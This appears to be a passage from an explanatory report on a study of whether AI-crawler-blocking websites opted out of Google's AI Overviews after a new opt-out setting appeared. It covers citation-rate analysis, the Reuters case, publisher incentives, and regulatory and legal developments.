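Almost no sites opted out in the first week. A second dataset lists each site's 50 most recent citations, and a site that opted out would get no new ones. A week after the opt-out setting became available, Google was still citing at least 99.5% of the 14,871 AI-blocking sites that had all 50 citations listed.

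The later results pages also show no sign that many sites opted out. Among sites that blocked Google-Extended and ranked on only one results page in a period, about 62% had no citation after the change, compared with 62% to 64% before. Small sites often go uncited by chance, so this measure could miss a few that opted out. If 3% of these sites had done so, the figure would have risen by only about one percentage point.

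For a more sensitive test, Liu used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. The citation rate of sites blocking Google-Extended fell 0.6 points, from 45.0% to 44.4%, while the rate for sites that blocked no AI crawlers fell 2.2 points, from 50.3% to 48.1%. The blockers' rate therefore fell 1.6 points less, although extra departures should have made it fall more. In the full calculation, Liu followed the same site on the same search term and adjusted for its rank, which reduced the gap to 1.1 points.

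Blockers had already been gaining slightly on other sites before August. Adjusting for that trend reduces the gap to 0.3 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.86 points to a gain of 1.46. Google cited these sites about 43% of the time, so a loss of 0.86 points would mean that about 2% of them had opted out, beyond any departures among the other sites. Opting out was therefore rare even by the most cautious estimate.

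The result looks different if every citation counts equally, because a few huge sites then dominate. Amazon's citation rate fell from 60% to 25% in the first week. But the rates for eBay and Home Depot fell about as far without either site blocking Google-Extended, and Google was still citing Amazon in November. Liu thinks Google changed how it chose sources, which is much more likely than Amazon leaving.

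### The strange case of Reuters

Liu could track 423 of the larger AI-blocking sites individually into November, and only Reuters lost all its citations. Before 31 August, Google cited Reuters on 37% of the pages where it ranked, and in September the share rose to half. Between 2 and 19 November, Reuters ranked on 108 pages and was cited on none, though its listings kept their snippets.

That looks very much like the new setting, and Andraos had said Reuters would probably test it. But Reuters hasn't confirmed this, and another site in the data fell to zero for several weeks in the summer and then returned. The only confirmed case is still Zyppy, which left for a month in September.

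If Reuters did leave, that makes one large blocker in 423, or 0.24%. Allowing for chance, the true share could be as high as 1.3%.

The study could have missed some smaller withdrawals. A cautious publisher might leave for a short trial and return between two captures, or a site might exclude only one directory. Liu also had to use AI-crawler blocking as an imperfect sign that an owner might want to leave. Nearly two-thirds of the sites blocking Google-Extended did so through Cloudflare, a web services company that lets owners block a whole list of AI crawlers with one click.

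### Why did they stay?

Liu thinks a likely reason is that leaving hurts a site that does it alone. An opinion article on Search Engine Land made the same point, arguing that if Expedia opted out, people would still plan holidays and Google would show them other sites.

Suppose ten gardening sites share the clicks from 1,000 lawn searches equally. At roughly the click rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, each site gets 38 clicks when there is an AI Overview, perhaps three of them from its citation there. If only one site opts out of AI Overviews, it drops to 35. If all ten opted out and Google could no longer write the summary, each would get 61. But any one of them could then opt back in and be the only site cited, and in practice Google could draw on an eleventh site.

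This explanation fits sites that are easy to replace better than it fits a site with something nobody else has. If the gardening site is the only one that tested a new weedkiller, the AI Overview might be much worse without it, and more people might scroll down and click.

The short period probably also contributed to the low uptake. Liu found that, of the heavily cited sites that block Google-Extended today, only 22% to 29% had done so within 60 days of its launch. If the new setting spreads at that pace, the 1.3% upper limit for large blockers in November could grow to about 5% or 6%, which is still far below the third in Schwartz's poll.

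Some small sites may not have withdrawn because their owners didn't know about the setting, particularly those that relied on Cloudflare's list and may never have opened the new page in Search Console. Liu didn't survey owners, so nobody knows how many. Low awareness can't be the main reason, though, because the 5,440 sites whose owners had written their own rule against Google-Extended showed no sign of withdrawing either. Large publishers had been discussing the setting since June.

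The lack of click data is harder to dismiss, because Liu's data end twelve days before Google began publishing clicks. Wilson-Beales suggests that publishers use the new figures to help decide whether to opt out. The figures may lead more publishers to stay than to leave, because they show the visits a site would lose by opting out but not the visits it might regain.

Before the order, Cohen and Davies (2026) predicted in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* that publishers wouldn't use an opt-out because they depend on search traffic. So far the prediction has been right. Liu goes further and concludes that the old search penalty wasn't what kept most sites in AI Overviews. That fits the data, but it doesn't mean publishers are happy with the summaries. A site can wish they didn't exist and still prefer to appear in them as long as its competitors do.

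Stuart Forrest, formerly of the publisher Bauer Media, feared in June that Google would use low take-up of the controls as proof that publishers were satisfied. Google must tell the CMA how many publishers use each control, so the CMA will have better numbers than Liu's.

### Refusal and payment

The right to opt out of AI Overviews could help even a publisher that never uses it. Under the old rules, a newspaper could withhold its articles from AI Overviews only by disappearing from Google, so Google had little reason to take that threat seriously or pay. The threat is now believable, but it is much more useful to publishers that Google would struggle to replace, or to many publishers acting together.

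Google pays some publishers. About 400 take part in its News AI licensing pilot, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Separately, Liu cites press reports from September that Google pays around a hundred invited publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer. It isn't clear whether the new setting improved any publisher's terms. The CMA says it will watch for such deals and, if needed, bring forward further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value".

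The European Commission is also investigating whether publishers could refuse to have their work used in AI Overviews, Liu notes, in case AT.40983, opened on 9 December 2025. Google can now cite a setting that works across Europe, but that doesn't settle whether it should have offered one from the start. Liu's November paper mentions no decision in the case.

Publishers have had less success in American courts. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, and the study-help company Chegg both sued Google in 2025 over the lack of a real way to opt out. A federal judge dismissed both cases in 2026, and both companies have appealed. Penske's case failed because it and Google had never made a formal deal, according to the headline of a Press Gazette report that Liu cites. That is a problem for the idea of a tie, which treats a listing in Search as one side of a deal.

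Neither Penske nor Chegg has withdrawn its sites, although both now can. In November, Google cited Penske's sites on 43% of the pages where they ranked, up from 38% before the setting became available, and Chegg on 35%, up from 31%.
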